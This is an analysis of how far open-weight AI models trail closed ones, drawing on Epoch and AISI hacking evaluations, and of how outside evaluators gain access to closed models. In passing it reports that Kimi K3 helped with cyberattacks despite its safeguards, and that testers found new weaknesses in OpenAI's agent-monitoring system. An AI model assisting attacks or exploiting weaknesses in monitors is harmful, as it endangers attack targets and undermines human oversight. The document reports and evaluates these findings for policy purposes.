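The benefit of keeping a model closed depends partly on how soon an open model can do the same things. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They used Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. In late April, for example, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4.

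The four-month figure depends on what counts as catching up. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results. They counted an open model as level with an earlier closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

They also warn that the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve results on public ones. Companies also don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may make them perform worse than they should.

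AISI measured hacking ability separately in July 2026. It compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. In one simulation, an attack on a company network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The lag of the best open model differs from test to test:

| Test | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
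| Epoch's index | 4 months (6 by the stricter method) |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | just under 7 months |
| Epoch's furniture-assembly test | about 7 months |

The open model in both AISI results is GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. During most of 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and the simulations have no defenders who respond to an attack. AISI probably also underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

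The open models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro made less progress.

A later test suggests that the newest closed models have pulled ahead again on the hardest tasks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on 41 security holes in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

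On these figures, keeping one model closed delays wide access to its abilities by several months to perhaps a year. Defenders can use the closed model during that time to find and repair security holes. The delay also depends on other companies, because an open equivalent appears only if one of them trains and releases it.

### Testing without public release

Some of the outside research on game programs did not strictly require public weights. To count Leela's endgame mistakes, for example, Haque and colleagues needed only the moves it chose in each position. A company could offer this kind of access through a server if it allowed a very large number of queries and did not block people for looking for weaknesses. It could also let visiting researchers read activations or compare checkpoints on its own machines.

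AI companies gave outside reviewers more access in 2026, and the resulting reviews showed that outsiders can find flaws and publish unwelcome conclusions without a public release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. In May, METR (2026) used non-public material to review part of an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research, and stated publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In October, METR published the results of a three-week test by one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, who found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents.

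The arrangements became closer that autumn. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its first assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. Checkpoints and training data are more than most open-weight releases include.

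The terms vary a good deal. Those for Anthropic come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*:

| Who | What they can examine | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | most internal systems, but not the model's architecture or customer data | METR; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
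| SecureBio at Anthropic | the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | selected models, some unreleased, with training data and records of flagged behaviour | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Anyone with open weights | the weights, but often not the training data | the researcher |

The companies did not agree to these publication rights immediately. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that on October 5 both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

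Researchers also criticised the limits on OpenAI's programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

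A more basic limitation is that the companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, which it pays for the work and with which it already ran a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, but most researchers would still lack access.

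### The case for release and the case for restriction

The best argument for open release is that nobody knows in advance who will find the important flaw. Leela's developers did not commission the studies of look-ahead, including the one that found the network discarding winning moves in its last layers. Critics of those studies could examine the same network, which is impossible when only one approved team has access. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat the research. If an equivalent open model will appear within months, withholding a model gives up these benefits and only briefly delays open access to its capabilities.

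The best argument for restriction is that wrongly withholding a model is easier to correct than wrongly releasing one. A company that keeps a harmless model closed can release it a year later, with a year of research and use lost, but it can never take back a dangerous model it has released. A delay of a few months can also help if defenders use it to fix the security holes that the model can find. METR's work shows that some independent scrutiny is possible while a model is closed.

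The argument for restriction is stronger when a model would give the public a seriously dangerous ability for the first time. Experience with open game-playing programs offers little evidence against restricting such a model, because no Go or chess program posed a comparable danger. If a model adds little to what people can already download, the argument for release is stronger, and the experience with KataGo and Leela is more relevant. Finding out which kind of model a company has requires testing before release, preferably by people the company did not choose.
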